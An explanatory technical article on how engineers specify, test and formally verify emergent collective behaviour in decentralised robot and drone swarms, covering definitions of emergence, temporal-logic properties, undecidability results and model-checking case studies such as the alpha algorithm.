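# Verifying and Testing Emergent Behaviour in Decentralised Autonomous Systems

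## Collective behaviour without a central controller

A decentralised autonomous system is a group of machines, such as drones, warehouse robots or self-driving cars, in which each machine decides what to do from its own sensors and the messages it receives. No central computer directs the group. Engineers like this arrangement because the group can keep working when single machines or radio links fail. It also makes the group hard to approve for use, because the behaviour people care about most, such as staying together and avoiding collisions, depends on how the machines interact, so nobody can find it by reading one machine's program.

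In 2019 Will Roper, then the US Air Force's acquisition chief, asked how to certify a drone swarm, how to test and evaluate it, and who owns it. Ownership was a practical question because a swarm might be a weapon system in its own right, a feature of the aircraft that uses it, or a separate programme that plugs into many aircraft. Roper had already faced the testing problem in an earlier Pentagon post, when he wanted to release about a hundred Perdix micro-drones from fighter jets. His superiors asked for each drone's flight plan. He could not provide one because the drones would work out their own paths, but he could draw a box and make sure they stayed inside it.

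### Agents and collective properties

An agent is one machine with its own sensors and controller, acting within a group. Under decentralised control, each agent decides what to do based on its own observations and other agents' messages. *Haptic Shared Control for Multi-Robot Systems* (2026) describes a centralised system as one in which a single controller oversees the group and has to communicate with every agent.

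A collective property is a statement about the whole group that nobody can check by looking at one agent. "Every drone stays inside Roper's box" falls just outside this definition, because it splits into one claim per drone, and an engineer can check each with a map and a position fix. "No two drones come within two metres of each other" is a collective property, since whether one drone complies depends on where the others are. Radio contact is a subtler case, because every drone can have a working link to some neighbour while the group has broken into two halves that cannot reach each other.

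*AERoS* (Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues, 2023), which sets out a process for assuring the safety of robot swarms, reviewed the ISO standards for service and industrial robots and found that they address individual robots but not safety at the level of the swarm. A manufacturer could therefore meet all of these standards and still have no evidence about the swarm as a whole.

### Three uses of the word "swarm"

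In a choreographed drone light show, one computer works out beforehand where each aircraft should be at each moment, and each aircraft flies its own timed path. Because the whole group's planned behaviour is stored in a file, someone can check before take-off whether any two paths come too close. The remaining risks are wind, position errors and breakdowns.

Other groups have one human operator, who gives them goals or routes from a ground station. Zhou and Hunt (2026), in *Facultative Swarming*, treat this operator as the de facto central planner and count fatigue, distraction and a failed link among the ways the group can lose its planner. Evidence about such a group has to cover the operator and the radio link as well as the aircraft.

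*Robot Swarms as Hybrid Systems* (2022) describes robot swarms as groups of robots that sense and communicate only over short range and have no access to central control or global knowledge, so nothing predefines their collective behaviour at the global level. The designer writes local rules and cannot assume that they will produce the intended global behaviour. According to *Swarm Choreography Made Simple* (2026), which reports experiments with five small drones, a key challenge is ensuring that locally computed actions add up to the intended motion of the whole group.

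Spectators cannot always tell by watching a drone display whether it has a central controller. *Decentralised Drone Swarm Formation under Silent Failures with ACO Pheromone Claims* (2026) describes drones that form a prescribed picture, as in a light show, using only local decisions. A drone that crashes sends no signal that it has failed. The design deliberately keeps one requirement, collision avoidance, out of the swarm rules.

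*Classifying Emergence in Robot Swarms* (Vega and Nowzari, 2025) reports that engineers tend to call a light show a swarm, while biologists tend not to. Under the paper's checklist, a swarm consists of several similar agents with a recognisable group behaviour. Each agent must sense and act for itself and interact locally, without a leader or outside control. The light show does not qualify because its units lack this agency and are centrally controlled.

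The boundaries can also move during a mission. Zhou and Hunt propose fleets that follow a central planner while conditions allow and fall back on local rules when they do not. In one of their examples, a planner routes hundreds of warehouse robots. When a jam makes planning too demanding in one sector, the robots there switch to simple local avoidance while the rest of the building stays under central control. The switching rule compares two estimates for each region: the burden of central control plus a penalty for local stresses such as lost bandwidth, and the burden of local control plus the later effort of making the fleet's information consistent again. Separate thresholds for switching out and switching back keep the system from alternating rapidly between modes. Approving such a fleet takes more work because evidence about the planned mode does not carry over to the local one, and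 the switch itself needs checking.

### What "emergent" means

Emergent behaviour is group behaviour that arises from interactions between agents and is not specified in any agent's rules. This definition is enough for many purposes, but it provides no criterion for deciding disputed cases, and philosophers and engineers have proposed different ones.

In *Weak Emergence*, Bedau (1997) describes a system made of parts and a rule, the microdynamic, that determines how the parts' states change from one moment to the next. A large-scale state of the system is weakly emergent if and only if one can derive it from the microdynamic and the system's external conditions "but only by simulation". Simulation means applying the rule repeatedly until the state appears or fails to appear. External conditions include the starting state, anything that enters from outside, and the outcomes of chance events.

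His main example is John Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that are either alive or dead. A dead cell comes alive when exactly three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a living cell survives with two or three living neighbours. The rule alone shows that a square block of four living cells never changes. The R pentomino, a pattern of five cells, throws out debris in all directions, and as far as anyone knows the only way to learn whether it grows forever is to run it. It stabilises after 1,103 steps, in a region of 51 by 109 cells. Its bounded growth is weakly emergent, unlike the permanence of the block.

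Bedau treats the need to simulate as a fact about the system, independent of what anyone has discovered. Even a calculator of unlimited power would have to simulate, though it would work faster than a human. Weakly emergent behaviour is still predictable in principle, because a simulation gives the answer once the rule and all external conditions are known. Where the starting state varies, one can run many random grids, count how often a pattern appears, and estimate its probability. Engineers who test swarms in simulation reason in much the same way. However, safety requirements state what must never happen, and even in this simple world a simulation alone cannot establish that. The claim that the R pentomino never grows again after step 1,103 rests on recognising that the leftover shapes repeat for ever, which takes reasoning rather than a further run.

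Vega and Nowzari make the classification depend on what the observer knows or believes about a system's inner workings. In their example, six agents move steadily round a circle, and an observer can record every position but nothing else. The same recorded positions could come from three different systems. The agents might be points on one rigid turning wheel, which involves no emergence. They might be separate objects that follow outside forces or preset paths without responding to one another, which counts as nominal emergence. Or they might be robots with a one-bit sensor, each turning one way at full rate when it detects another robot and the other way when it does not. This is weak emergence, because feedback between the agents produces the circle. In the paper's notation, an agent's motion in the nominal case is f(pᵢ, uᵢ, t), a function of its own state, its control input and time.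 In the weak case it is f(P, uᵢ, t), where P stands for the states of all the agents.

The two accounts disagree about which systems are emergent, as well as about the observer. Suppose two drones hold a fixed distance from each other by simple feedback. Vega and Nowzari would call the result weakly emergent, because each drone's motion depends on the other's. Bedau's definition excludes it, because a few lines of algebra predict the spacing without simulation. Whether his definition is objective is less settled than his text suggests. *Strengthening Weak Emergence* recounts an objection by Wilson (2013) that a definition based on what one can or cannot derive can only concern knowledge, whatever its author intended.

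Bedau's account is useful for assurance because it draws attention to shortcuts that avoid simulation. One property of a swarm may have a short proof, while another can be established only by simulating the swarm. The observer-dependent account is useful because testers have access to different information. A developer can read the controllers, but an outside tester who sees only flight tracks may be unable to tell a scripted group from a reactive one. Vega and Nowzari point out that systems that look alike in controlled surroundings can behave very differently once something disturbs them.

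### What one can require of a group

A safety property requires that something bad never happens. For example, a group of drones might have to keep the distance |pᵢ(t) − pⱼ(t)| at two metres or more for every pair i and j and every time t. If the drones break this rule, they do so at a definite moment, and a recording up to that moment proves it.

A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens, such as every drone that receives a recall signal eventually landing. No finite recording can refute this, since a drone still in the air at the end of the trial might have landed a minute later. Engineers commonly add a deadline to make the property testable. *AERoS*, which uses a robot-run public cloakroom as its example, requires every robot outside the delivery site to move at least once every 100 seconds. The deadline turns the liveness property into a safety property, because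 a recording of a robot standing still for 101 seconds is enough to show a violation, but engineers must then justify the number they chose.

Quantitative properties specify how much or how often something must happen. For example, the whole group must land within ten minutes of recall with probability at least 0.99. Some of the cloakroom requirements contain no probability, such as the requirement that fewer than 10% of the robots stand still outside the delivery site at any given time. Others limit how much performance may decline under faults. If communication fails completely in 10% of the swarm, the number of stationary robots must rise by less than 10%. Such requirements suit large groups, where at least one robot is nearly always broken.

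### Verification, validation, and test and evaluation

Verification means checking whether a system meets its written requirements, and validation means checking whether it will do its job in the real world. Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues (2024) use the terms this way in *Autonomous Robotic Swarms* when they return to the cloakroom example. An engineer who shows that a group of drones always keeps two metres apart has verified that requirement. But if gusts at the intended site regularly throw a drone three metres sideways, the requirement was wrong, and only validation would reveal that.

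Formal verification is mathematical proof that a model of a system satisfies a stated property. In model checking, a common technique, a computer examines every reachable state of the model and either confirms the property or returns a counterexample, a sequence of states that leads to a violation. Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues (2019) argued in *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems* that testing and simulation alone cannot provide enough evidence to certify autonomous robots, so they surveyed formal methods.

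Test and evaluation is the organised programme of trials and analysis used to decide whether to field a system. It draws on verification and validation. Roper's question about ownership belongs with his question about testing because someone has to commission the trials of the group and answer for the result.

Published research includes few outdoor trials of real robot groups. *Robust Safety Assurance for Robotic Swarms Using Decentralized Collision Verification* (Phillips, Tran and Bradley, 2026) surveys 330 papers that presented new methods for controlling, verifying or tasking swarms, drawn from five years of four robotics and control conferences. Only 8% included an outdoor experiment, and only 1%, or about three papers, included one with more than three drones. The survey does not cover unpublished work by companies or armed forces.

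### Four kinds of assurance

The ISO vocabulary for systems and software engineering describes assurance as planned activity that gives "adequate confidence that an entity will fulfil requirements for quality". An assurance case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The evidence for a decentralised group comes in four forms, which support quite different claims.

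A proof about a model shows that every run the model allows has the required property, but it does not cover what the model omits or gets wrong, which can be substantial. The formal model in the 2024 cloakroom study, for example, counts how many of the five robots are in each of six states, such as searching or avoiding an obstacle, but does not represent each robot individually. Its probabilities come from data averaged over 1,000 runs of a simple simulator and sorted into five bands. A theorem about this model therefore describes an average swarm and could miss a single run in which one robot blocks the fire exit.

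Statistical model checking uses random simulation runs to estimate a probability at a stated confidence level, rather than providing certainty. For example, if 1,000 independent runs produce no collisions, one can claim with 95% confidence that fewer than about three runs in a thousand would end in a collision. This does not rule out rarer failures or cover conditions that the simulator never generates. Published evidence often falls well short of this standard. According to *Decentralised Drone Swarm Formation under Silent Failures with ACO Pheromone Claims*, work on swarm algorithms as live flight controllers often rests on one scenario and a few random seeds.

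Falsification is a directed search for simulation runs in which the system breaks its requirements. One such run disproves the claim that the simulated system never breaks them, and gives engineers something to repair. If the search finds none, the system may have no failures, or the search may have missed them.

In runtime assurance, a monitor checks a condition during operation and overrides the controller when the system is about to violate it. Phillips and colleagues tested a version of this outdoors on eight small quadrotors. Each drone repeatedly computes a region that should contain every position and velocity it could reach in the next four seconds, broadcasts it by radio, and takes avoiding action if it overlaps with a region received from another drone. One round took about half a second, mostly for the broadcast. The eight drones avoided all collisions, but they made only six flights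 as a group, too few to put a tight bound on the collision rate. Runtime assurance covers only the hazard it monitors, and it fails even there when the position fixes, the messages or the assumed limits on the drones' motion are wrong.

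## Why collective properties are hard to prove

To prove something about a group, engineers have to state the property exactly, combine facts about single agents into a fact about the group, handle an enormous number of joint states, and often cover groups of every size. Better algorithms and faster computers make the number of states easier to handle. The other three tasks each include a difficulty that no amount of computing removes, although engineers can often work around it.

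### Stating the property

Farrell, Luckcuck and Fisher (2018), in *Robotics and Integrated Formal Methods*, report that developers often find a swarm's local rules by trial and error. According to *On Specifying for Trustworthiness* (2022), conventional methods are adequate for specifying individual robots, but specifying properties of the swarm is the open challenge. Winfield, Sa and colleagues explored temporal logic for this, using a simplified swarm linked by radio. Temporal logic adds operators for time to ordinary logic. The two basic ones are □p ("p holds at every moment from now on") and ◇p ("p holds at some moment from now on").

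Let C mean that the radio network is connected, so that every drone can reach every other, directly or through relays. "The swarm stays together" then has at least two reasonable translations:

- Always connected: □C.
- Reconnection: □(¬C → ◇≤k C), meaning that whenever the network splits, it is connected again within k steps.

Suppose three drones fly in a line with a radio range of 10 metres, and k is 3.

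| Step | Positions (m) | Largest gap (m) | Connected? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 8, 16 | 8 | Yes |
| 1 | 0, 8, 19 | 11 | No |
| 2 | 0, 8, 20 | 12 | No |
| 3 and after | 0, 8, 17 | 9 | Yes |

This run violates "always connected" at step 1 but satisfies "reconnection". Any run that satisfies "always connected" also satisfies "reconnection", because the network never splits.

The right choice depends on the mission. A group that must be able to receive an abort order at any moment needs the stricter formula, while a search team may tolerate a few seconds of silence. "Reconnection" also has a loophole, since with k at 3, a network that is split for three steps out of every four, forever, still satisfies it. Unless C refers only to working drones, one drone that permanently loses its radio makes the whole swarm violate both formulas. A model checker cannot determine whether a formula expresses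 what people wanted, because their wishes are not part of the model, so someone has to look at runs like this one and decide.

### Correct parts, faulty whole

Two robots are enough to show how sensible local rules can fail to produce the intended group behaviour.

Suppose a warehouse corridor is wide enough for only one robot, and every robot follows the same rule: drive forward if the next two metres are clear, and otherwise stop and wait. A robot tested alone never hits anything, and if a person or trolley blocks its way and later moves on, it still reaches the far end. But if two of these robots enter from opposite ends, each stops and waits for the other to leave, and both wait for ever. This is called a deadlock. The safety property, that the robots never collide, still holds. The liveness property, that each robot eventually gets through, fails even though both robots follow their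 rule.

A more accommodating rule, under which each robot backs out when it meets another, can also fail. Both robots back out, find the corridor clear, and drive in again. This endless activity without progress is called livelock, and researchers are still working on detecting it, as in *Practical Livelock Analysis in Parameterized Unidirectional Rings* (2026). Both failures come from symmetry, because identical robots with mirror-image observations take mirror-image actions.

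*Keeping a Crowd Safe* (Esparza, 2014) examines which forms of communication allow identical processes to break such a symmetry by producing one leader. Broadcasting allows it because the process that sends a message becomes the leader and all those that receive it become followers. In the corridor, the first robot to transmit would go ahead and the other would back out. This works only if one robot transmits at a time and the other always receives the message, which real radios do not guarantee. Giving each robot a permanent number would also work, with the lower number going first.

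Assume-guarantee reasoning builds a proof about the group from separate proofs about its members. Each proof shows that if an agent's surroundings satisfy assumption A, the agent guarantees G. The engineer must then show that the other agents' guarantees make A true. In the corridor, an engineer can prove that each robot eventually leaves if whatever stands in front of it eventually moves away. But robots 1 and 2 each depend on the other's guarantee. If both stand still for ever, both assumptions are false and both if-then statements remain true, so these statements alone do not prove that either robot leaves.

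Circular dependence of this kind is sometimes harmless. Suppose each robot keeps its distance at the next step provided that the other has kept its distance so far. If the robots start far enough apart, a step-by-step proof shows that they never collide. The same argument cannot start with "eventually moves away", because that condition sets no deadline for the other robot to act. A liveness proof needs some order among the agents in which at least one can make progress without waiting for the rest.

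A token can supply that order. Suppose the robots share one electronic permit, and a robot may enter the corridor only while it holds the permit and must pass it on when it leaves. The holder always finds the corridor empty, so it gets out without depending on the others, and they can safely assume that their turn will come. *Parameterized Synthesis* (2014) applies this idea to rings of processes that pass a token. A requirement that concerns each process separately holds in a ring of any size exactly when it holds for one process with a single partner that only receives the token and eventually sends it on.

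The assumptions must also hold when faults occur. If a robot breaks down while holding the permit, it blocks all the others and the proof no longer applies. Correct parts do not logically guarantee a correct whole, but with effort engineers can often find assumptions that the other agents fulfil.

### The number of joint states

A robot on a grid of 8 by 8 cells, facing one of four directions, has 8 × 8 × 4 = 256 possible states. A joint state records the state of every robot at once, so the numbers multiply. Three robots have 256³ (about 17 million) joint states, and ten have 256¹⁰ (about 1.2 × 10²⁴). A computer examining a billion joint states per second would take 17 milliseconds for three robots and about 38 million years for ten. Excluding joint states in which robots share a cell still leaves about 16 million for three robots. Adding one bit of memory to each robot, such as "loaded"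 or "empty", multiplies the figure for ten robots by 1,024.

Timing adds further behaviours. If all robots act in lockstep and their rules leave no choice, each joint state has exactly one successor. If any one or more of the ten robots may act at a given step, a joint state can have up to 1,023 successors. *Parameterized Verification of Algorithms for Oblivious Robots on a Ring* (Sangnier, Sznajder and colleagues, 2017) also describes a fully asynchronous mode, in which each robot observes, computes and moves at its own pace. A robot may then act on an outdated observation. For example, if robot A detects a free cell and pauses, robot B may enter the cell before A completes its planned move, and A then hits B. To capture this, the model has to store each robot's last observation and whether the robot is about to look or to move.

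An open environment contains things the designer does not control. A single person walking on the same grid multiplies the number of joint states by 64. Ten robots form 45 pairs, and if the radio link between each pair can be up or down, every arrangement of the robots allows about 35 trillion patterns of working links. Farrell and colleagues note that modellers often ignore the environment or assume it is static and known beforehand, and that more realistic models are often too large to analyse.

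The grid is a simplification. *Robot Swarms as Hybrid Systems* instead models continuous motion with equations and adds jumps between control modes, and the combined model grows exponentially in both modes and jumps. No algorithm can decide for every such model whether it can reach a given state. The tools therefore compute a set that contains every reachable state and possibly some unreachable ones. If this set contains no collision, the modelled robots are safe. A collision in the set may be real or may come only from the approximation.

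An exhaustive search of a fixed group with finitely many states, however, would always finish given enough time and memory. Malkis notes in *Reachability in Multithreaded Programs Is Polynomial in the Number of Threads* that deciding which states a fixed set of interleaved finite-state programs can reach is PSPACE-complete. The memory needed grows only polynomially with the length of the programs, but no known method avoids exponential running time in the worst case. Symmetry reduction, which treats identical robots as interchangeable, is one way to reduce the search.

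### Undecidability

Exhaustively searching the states of a ten-robot system does not prove that a property holds for eleven robots. The search is finite for each group size, but as Esparza points out, brute force can cover only finitely many sizes. A proof for every size must cover an infinite family of systems.

A yes-or-no question is undecidable if no algorithm can answer it correctly in finite time for every possible input. The standard example is the halting problem, the question of whether a given program ever stops. Apt and Kozen (1986) showed in *Limits for automatic verification of finite-state concurrent systems* that verification for an arbitrary number of processes is undecidable in general, even when each process has only finitely many states, as summarised in *Safety Verification of Wait-Only Non-Blocking Broadcast Protocols* (2024).

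Esparza sketches a proof that uses a Turing machine, an idealised computer with a long tape divided into cells. A head moves along the tape one cell at a time, reading and writing symbols according to a finite table of instructions. In the proof, a line of agents replaces the tape, with one agent per cell. Each agent stores its cell's symbol and whether the head is there. The agent at the head's position also stores the machine's current control state. When the head moves, that agent sends a message to its left or right neighbour.

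Such a line can, for example, add one to a binary number. The rightmost agent receives the instruction "carry". If an agent storing 1 receives the instruction, it changes its digit to 0 and passes the instruction left. If an agent storing 0 receives it, the agent changes its digit to 1 and the addition ends. By repeating this, n agents can count up to 2ⁿ − 1. Adding agents gives the line more memory without making any single agent more complicated.

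The last step is to label the machine's halting state "unsafe". If the machine halts, it has used only a finite number of cells, so a line with that many cells reaches the unsafe state. If it never halts, no line of any length reaches that state. An algorithm that could decide whether lines of every length are safe would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

This construction relies on the agents having identities, so each can address its left and right neighbours. Suzuki (1988) showed that the problem remains undecidable for identical processes in a ring. In *Decidability in Parameterized Verification*, Bloem, Jacobs and colleagues describe Suzuki's processes as passing a single token in one direction, where the token can carry one of several values. *Parameterized Synthesis Case Study* (2014) cites a later proof that one bit on the token is enough for undecidability.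 If the token carries no information, broad classes of properties become decidable, because checking rings of two to five processes is enough to determine the answer for every ring size (a bound called a cutoff).

Robot swarms usually resemble another kind of system that Bloem and colleagues survey, networks in which a message reaches only the agents within range. If no messages are lost and the network can contain arbitrarily long chains of agents, it is undecidable whether any agent can ever reach a given state, except in the special case where all agents hear one another. In the proof, the agents first run a protocol that shuts down all but one leader and two chains. The leader then runs a program, and each chain stores a number that can grow as large as the chain's length allows. Two such counters are enough to imitate any Turing machine.

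Even robots without radio or memory can simulate a program. Sangnier and colleagues place 42 robots on a ring of positions, where each robot moves by a rule that depends only on the distances it observes. The number of robots is fixed, but the ring may have any size. The gaps between robots store two counters and the current instruction, so a larger ring can hold larger counts. One robot chooses its move from the starting arrangement but delays making it. If the program halts, another robot moves into the position between the two, and the delayed robot then makes its move and collides with it. A collision is therefore possible if and only if the program halts.

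Whether the 42 robots can collide becomes decidable if they all act in lockstep, because the problem allows them to start from any collision-free arrangement. The arrangement just before a collision is therefore itself a permitted start, so an algorithm only has to check single steps. This shortcut fails when robots act on old observations, since their next moves then depend on more than their current positions. Whether the robots always reach a goal is undecidable even when they act in lockstep.

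Collective computation can also be useful to designers. *TuringMobile* (2017) describes a formation of three memoryless robots that together imitate one robot with memory. Esparza points out that a result showing that a crowd is hard to verify also shows that the crowd can carry out complex computations.

Kari (1994) proved that every non-trivial property of the limit sets of cellular automata is undecidable. The limit set of a cellular automaton, such as the Game of Life, is the set of configurations that can still occur after arbitrarily many steps. For a global update rule F, this is the intersection of F(X), F²(X), F³(X) and so on, where X is the set of all configurations. A property is non-trivial if the limit sets of some automata have it and those of others do not. People call this a Rice-type theorem because Rice's theorem establishes the same for the functions that computer programs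 compute.

Of these results, Kari's comes closest to the general question of which long-run patterns a local rule can produce, but it assumes infinitely many cells and no time limit, so engineers should apply it with care. A time limit reduces the question to a finite number of cases. In a row of cells where each responds only to itself and its two immediate neighbours, the states of two adjacent cells after 100 steps depend on 202 starting cells, and one could in principle try every combination.

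Later work has examined where the theorem applies. Guillon and Richard (2010), in *Revisiting the Rice Theorem of Cellular Automata*, found one decidable exception for one-dimensional automata whose cells have two states, namely whether the limit set contains every configuration. Di Lena and Margara (2009), in *Undecidable Properties of Limit Set Dynamics of Cellular Automata*, showed that no equally general theorem can hold for the way an automaton evolves within its limit set, although many properties of that evolution are undecidable. Delacourt (2021), in *Rice's theorem for generic limit sets of cellular automata*, proved that ignoring untypical behaviour does not make the problem easier, at least for a standard definition of the limit set designed to leave such behaviour out.

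### What remains provable

An undecidability theorem means that no single method works for every system, but a proof about a particular swarm may still be possible. For safety properties of finite-state agents, a tester can check groups of one, two, three and more agents in turn, and will eventually find an unsafe state if any group size can reach one. If none can, the search never ends, and the tester needs a further argument to know that it is safe to stop.

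Engineers can also choose designs and requirements for which a general method exists. Bloem and colleagues report that when every agent hears every broadcast, an algorithm can decide for all group sizes whether the agents can ever enter a forbidden state, but no algorithm can decide in general whether they will visit some desired state again and again. When agents interact only in pairs, algorithms can decide both questions. How engineers word a requirement can therefore determine whether it can be checked automatically.

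A decidable problem may still take far too long to solve. For anonymous agents that communicate by broadcast, Esparza reports that the worst-case time for the safety check grows faster than any primitive recursive function, a class that includes towers of exponents whose height increases with the size of the input. A particular system may not reach this worst case. According to *Model checking and abstraction to the aid of parameterized systems (a survey)*, combining methods can often reduce a problem about every group size to a check of a single finite-state system.

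## Exhaustive checking of a group of fixed size

Model checking works best on small groups of robots whose rules fit in a short table. An engineer describes each robot as a finite-state machine, combines the machines into one model of the group, and states the requirement in temporal logic. The model checker then searches the combined model. The alpha algorithm, a rule for keeping a swarm together by radio, is a good example because researchers have checked it under several sets of assumptions and reached different answers.

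### The alpha algorithm as a set of formulas

Nembrini's 2005 doctoral thesis describes the algorithm. Each robot can detect how many others are within radio range, but not where they are. It drives forward by default and regularly counts its neighbours. If the count falls below a threshold, α, the robot turns round, because the low count suggests that it is leaving the swarm. When the count recovers, it turns in a random direction, which stops the swarm from collapsing into a clump. A higher α produces a smaller, denser swarm.

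Winfield, Sa and colleagues (2005), in *On Formal Specification of Emergent Behaviours in Swarm Robotic Systems*, wrote a simplified version in temporal logic. They placed the robots on a grid with four possible headings, left out collision avoidance, and set α to 1, so that a robot turns back only when it has no neighbours at all. Four rules then describe each robot:

| Current mode | Neighbour in range? | Move | Next mode |
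|---|---|---|---|
| Forward | Yes | Straight on | Forward |
| Forward | No | Turn 180° and move | Coherence |
| Coherence | No | Straight on | Coherence |
| Coherence | Yes | Turn left or right and move | Forward |

The formula for the swarm joins the robots' formulas with "and", then adds π₁ ⊕ π₂ ⊕ … ⊕ πₙ, where πᵢ means that robot i acts at this step and ⊕ is "exclusive or". In the paper, this is meant to ensure that exactly one robot acts at a time. Under the usual definition, however, a chain of exclusive ors is true whenever an odd number of its parts are true, so with three robots the formula would also let all three act at once. Such mistakes are easy to make, and a model checker would accept the formula without reporting an error.

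The paper states two desired group properties:

- □◇(every robot has a neighbour): however long the swarm runs, there is always a later moment at which every robot has at least one neighbour.
- ◇□(every robot has at least k neighbours): from some moment on, no robot ever has fewer than k neighbours.

A swarm that has split into separate clusters can satisfy both properties. Winfield and colleagues found that an automated theorem prover could handle a finite version of their specification, but they did not report whether either property holds.

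### Searching for a loop

Dixon, Winfield and colleagues (2012) supplied that answer for very small swarms in *Towards Temporal Verification of Swarm Robotic Systems*, using the model checker NuSMV. They restored collision avoidance and used square grids with wrapped edges, so a robot leaving at the top re-enters at the bottom. Each robot's radio reached the eight surrounding cells. On a 5 by 5 grid, a robot has 25 possible positions, four headings and two modes, which gives 200 states. Two robots therefore have 40,000 joint states, and three have 8 million.

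They checked □◇conᵢ for each robot i, where conᵢ means that robot i has at least α neighbours. This is weaker than the first property above, because the robots may regain contact at different times. Any run that violates the weaker property also violates the stronger one.

The requirement that a robot always eventually regains contact is a liveness property, so no finite recording can refute it. But the model has finitely many states, so an endless run must revisit some of them. Robot i can therefore stay out of contact for ever only if the group can reach a loop of states in which robot i never has a neighbour. The model checker searches for such a loop. If one exists, the path into the loop and the loop itself form the counterexample; otherwise, the property holds on every run.

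NuSMV found this one for three robots that all move at the same time. Each pair of numbers gives a column and a row, and north means a higher row number.

| Step | Robot 1 | Robot 2 | Robot 3 | Robot 3 in contact? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0,0), north | (0,1), north | (1,0), south | Yes |
| 1 | (0,1), north | (0,2), north | (1,4), south | No |
| 2 | (0,2), north | (0,3), north | (1,0), north | No |
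| 3 | (0,3), north | (0,4), north | (1,1), north | No |
| 7 | (0,2), north | (0,3), north | (1,0), north | No |

Step 7 repeats step 2, so the loop can continue for ever. Robots 1 and 2 have each other as neighbours and never turn back. Robot 3 turns round as it should, but follows them at the same speed and never catches up.

Nembrini had already documented this weakness, which appears when a single link joins part of a swarm to the rest, and had designed a successor, the beta algorithm, to overcome it. The check found it automatically, however, and with only three robots, whereas earlier simulation studies typically used 40. Dixon and colleagues also ran a separate simulator with the settings from their counterexamples for simultaneous movement and saw runs of the same form.

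### Who moves when

A model of several robots must also specify the order in which they act. Dixon and colleagues tried four assumptions about this order, with two robots on grids from 5 by 5 to 8 by 8, and three robots on 5 by 5 and 6 by 6 grids.

| Timing | Meaning | Two robots | Three robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synchrony | All move at once | Holds | Fails |
| Strict turn-taking | One at a time, in a fixed order | Fails | Fails |
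| Non-strict turn-taking | One at a time, once each per round, in any order | Fails | Fails |
| Fair asynchrony | A robot may take any finite number of steps before the others move | Fails | Fails |

Strict turn-taking can separate even two robots that are both heading north. Robot 2 steps out of range. Robot 1 detects this, turns round and moves south before robot 2 can react. Robot 2 then turns round, and both head south with a gap between them that never closes.

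After studying the counterexamples, the researchers concluded that synchrony was the best approximation, because the real robots move at almost the same speed and check their radio contact several times during each movement step. Two robots that lose each other therefore turn back at nearly the same time. The researchers had expected fair asynchrony to be the most realistic choice, since real robots have no common clock and their motors differ slightly, but it allows one robot to take hundreds of steps while another stands still.

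This is a sensible physical argument, but the only positive results then depend on a timing assumption that the researchers adopted after the other three had failed. *Symmetry Reduction Enables Model Checking of More Complex Emergent Behaviours* (Antuña, Araiza-Illan and colleagues, 2019) leaves synchrony out of its comparison because synchrony allows two robots to swap cells, which real robots cannot do. Both objections have merit, and a more realistic model would let the robots' speeds differ within narrow limits, though it would have more states.

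With three robots moving simultaneously, the property still failed with a radio range of two cells instead of one. It also failed when α was 2, which requires each robot to stay in contact with both of the others. In the counterexample for α = 2, the swarm breaks up and all three robots end up heading north, each still trying to rejoin it.

### What symmetry reduction gained

If a whole swarm moves two cells east or rotates by 90 degrees, the robots' positions relative to one another stay the same, and so do their next decisions. The models above still count each shifted or rotated arrangement as a separate state. Antuña and colleagues removed these duplicates by fixing one robot in place, facing north, and recording the others relative to it. When this reference robot would move north, the model moves all the others south instead.

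On an 8 by 8 grid, a robot has 64 possible positions and four possible headings, so fixing one robot's position and heading should cut the number of joint states by a factor of 256. An extra variable in the new encoding halved the saving. For three robots on this grid, the number of reachable states fell from 68.1 million to about 0.5 million under fair asynchrony, and from 1.1 million to 0.2 million under strict turn-taking. The largest grid the researchers could check with three robots grew from 8 by 8 to 16 by 16. The time needed to check a 6 by 6 grid fell from almost ten hours to seven minutes.

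The method helped much less with increasing the number of robots. It removes roughly one robot's worth of states, however many robots there are, and each additional robot multiplies the total again. A full check of four robots on a 6 by 6 grid did not finish within the five-day limit. When the researchers restricted the starting positions, they found a counterexample with four robots, which was enough to disprove the property.

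### When the answer is a probability

The alpha models treat a random turn as a choice, and the property must hold for every possible outcome. A single sequence of turns that violates the property counts as a failure, however improbable it is. Probabilistic model checking instead assigns a probability to each outcome and calculates how likely the group is to satisfy the property.

*Formal Verification of Probabilistic Swarm Behaviours* (Konur, Dixon and Fisher, 2010) applies probabilistic model checking to a swarm of foraging robots, using a tool called PRISM. Each robot searches for food, tries to grab what it finds, carries it to a nest, and rests. If it runs out of time while searching or grabbing, it returns without food. In one set of experiments, a robot that has found food has, at each time step, a 0.8 probability of grabbing it, a 0.1 probability of losing sight of it, and a 0.1 probability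 of having to try again. The probability p that it grabs the food before losing sight of it therefore satisfies p = 0.8 + 0.1p, so p = 8/9, or about 0.89. The 50-second time limit makes no noticeable difference to this result. A probabilistic model checker solves a system of such equations, with one unknown for each state.

Unlike statistical model checking, this calculation has no sampling error, but its result is only as accurate as the probabilities it uses. Suppose a robot has 50 chances to find food. If each chance succeeds with probability 0.05, the robot finds food about 92% of the time. If the true probability is 0.02, it finds food only 64% of the time. Counterexamples also become harder to use. If a swarm falls short of a required 0.99 probability of reaching its goal, the shortfall may come from the combined probability of thousands of different failing runs, with no single run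 for an engineer to study and fix.

Konur and colleagues could not combine even tens of separate robot models, so they used a counting abstraction like the cloakroom model's. Equations update the number of robots in each state at every step. If 20 robots are searching and each has a 10% chance of finding food, two of them move to "grabbing". The model rounds fractions to whole robots. The abstraction let them analyse swarms of 100 to 500 robots.

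One of their questions was whether the swarm's total energy would be at or above its starting level from 2,000 seconds onwards. They let the number of robots range from 100 to 500 and the probability of finding food range from 0 to 1. PRISM returned 0.59. The counting model replaces individual chance events with average flows, so a swarm with fixed settings appears to have only one possible future. The 0.59 would then mainly reflect the share of settings under which the swarm keeps its energy up, not the chance that a given swarm does so. The paper's simulations fit this reading, since a swarm of 100 gained energy when the probability of finding food was above 0.5 and lost energy when it was below.

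The basic version also contains very little interaction. It leaves out collision avoidance, and a robot's chance of finding food does not depend on how many others are searching, so 500 robots behave like five separate groups of 100. In a second version, robots leave the nest more readily when many others have just returned with food, and less readily when many have returned without any. For swarms of 100 to 200 robots, PRISM gave a probability of 0.99 that at least ten robots would be searching after 2,000 seconds.

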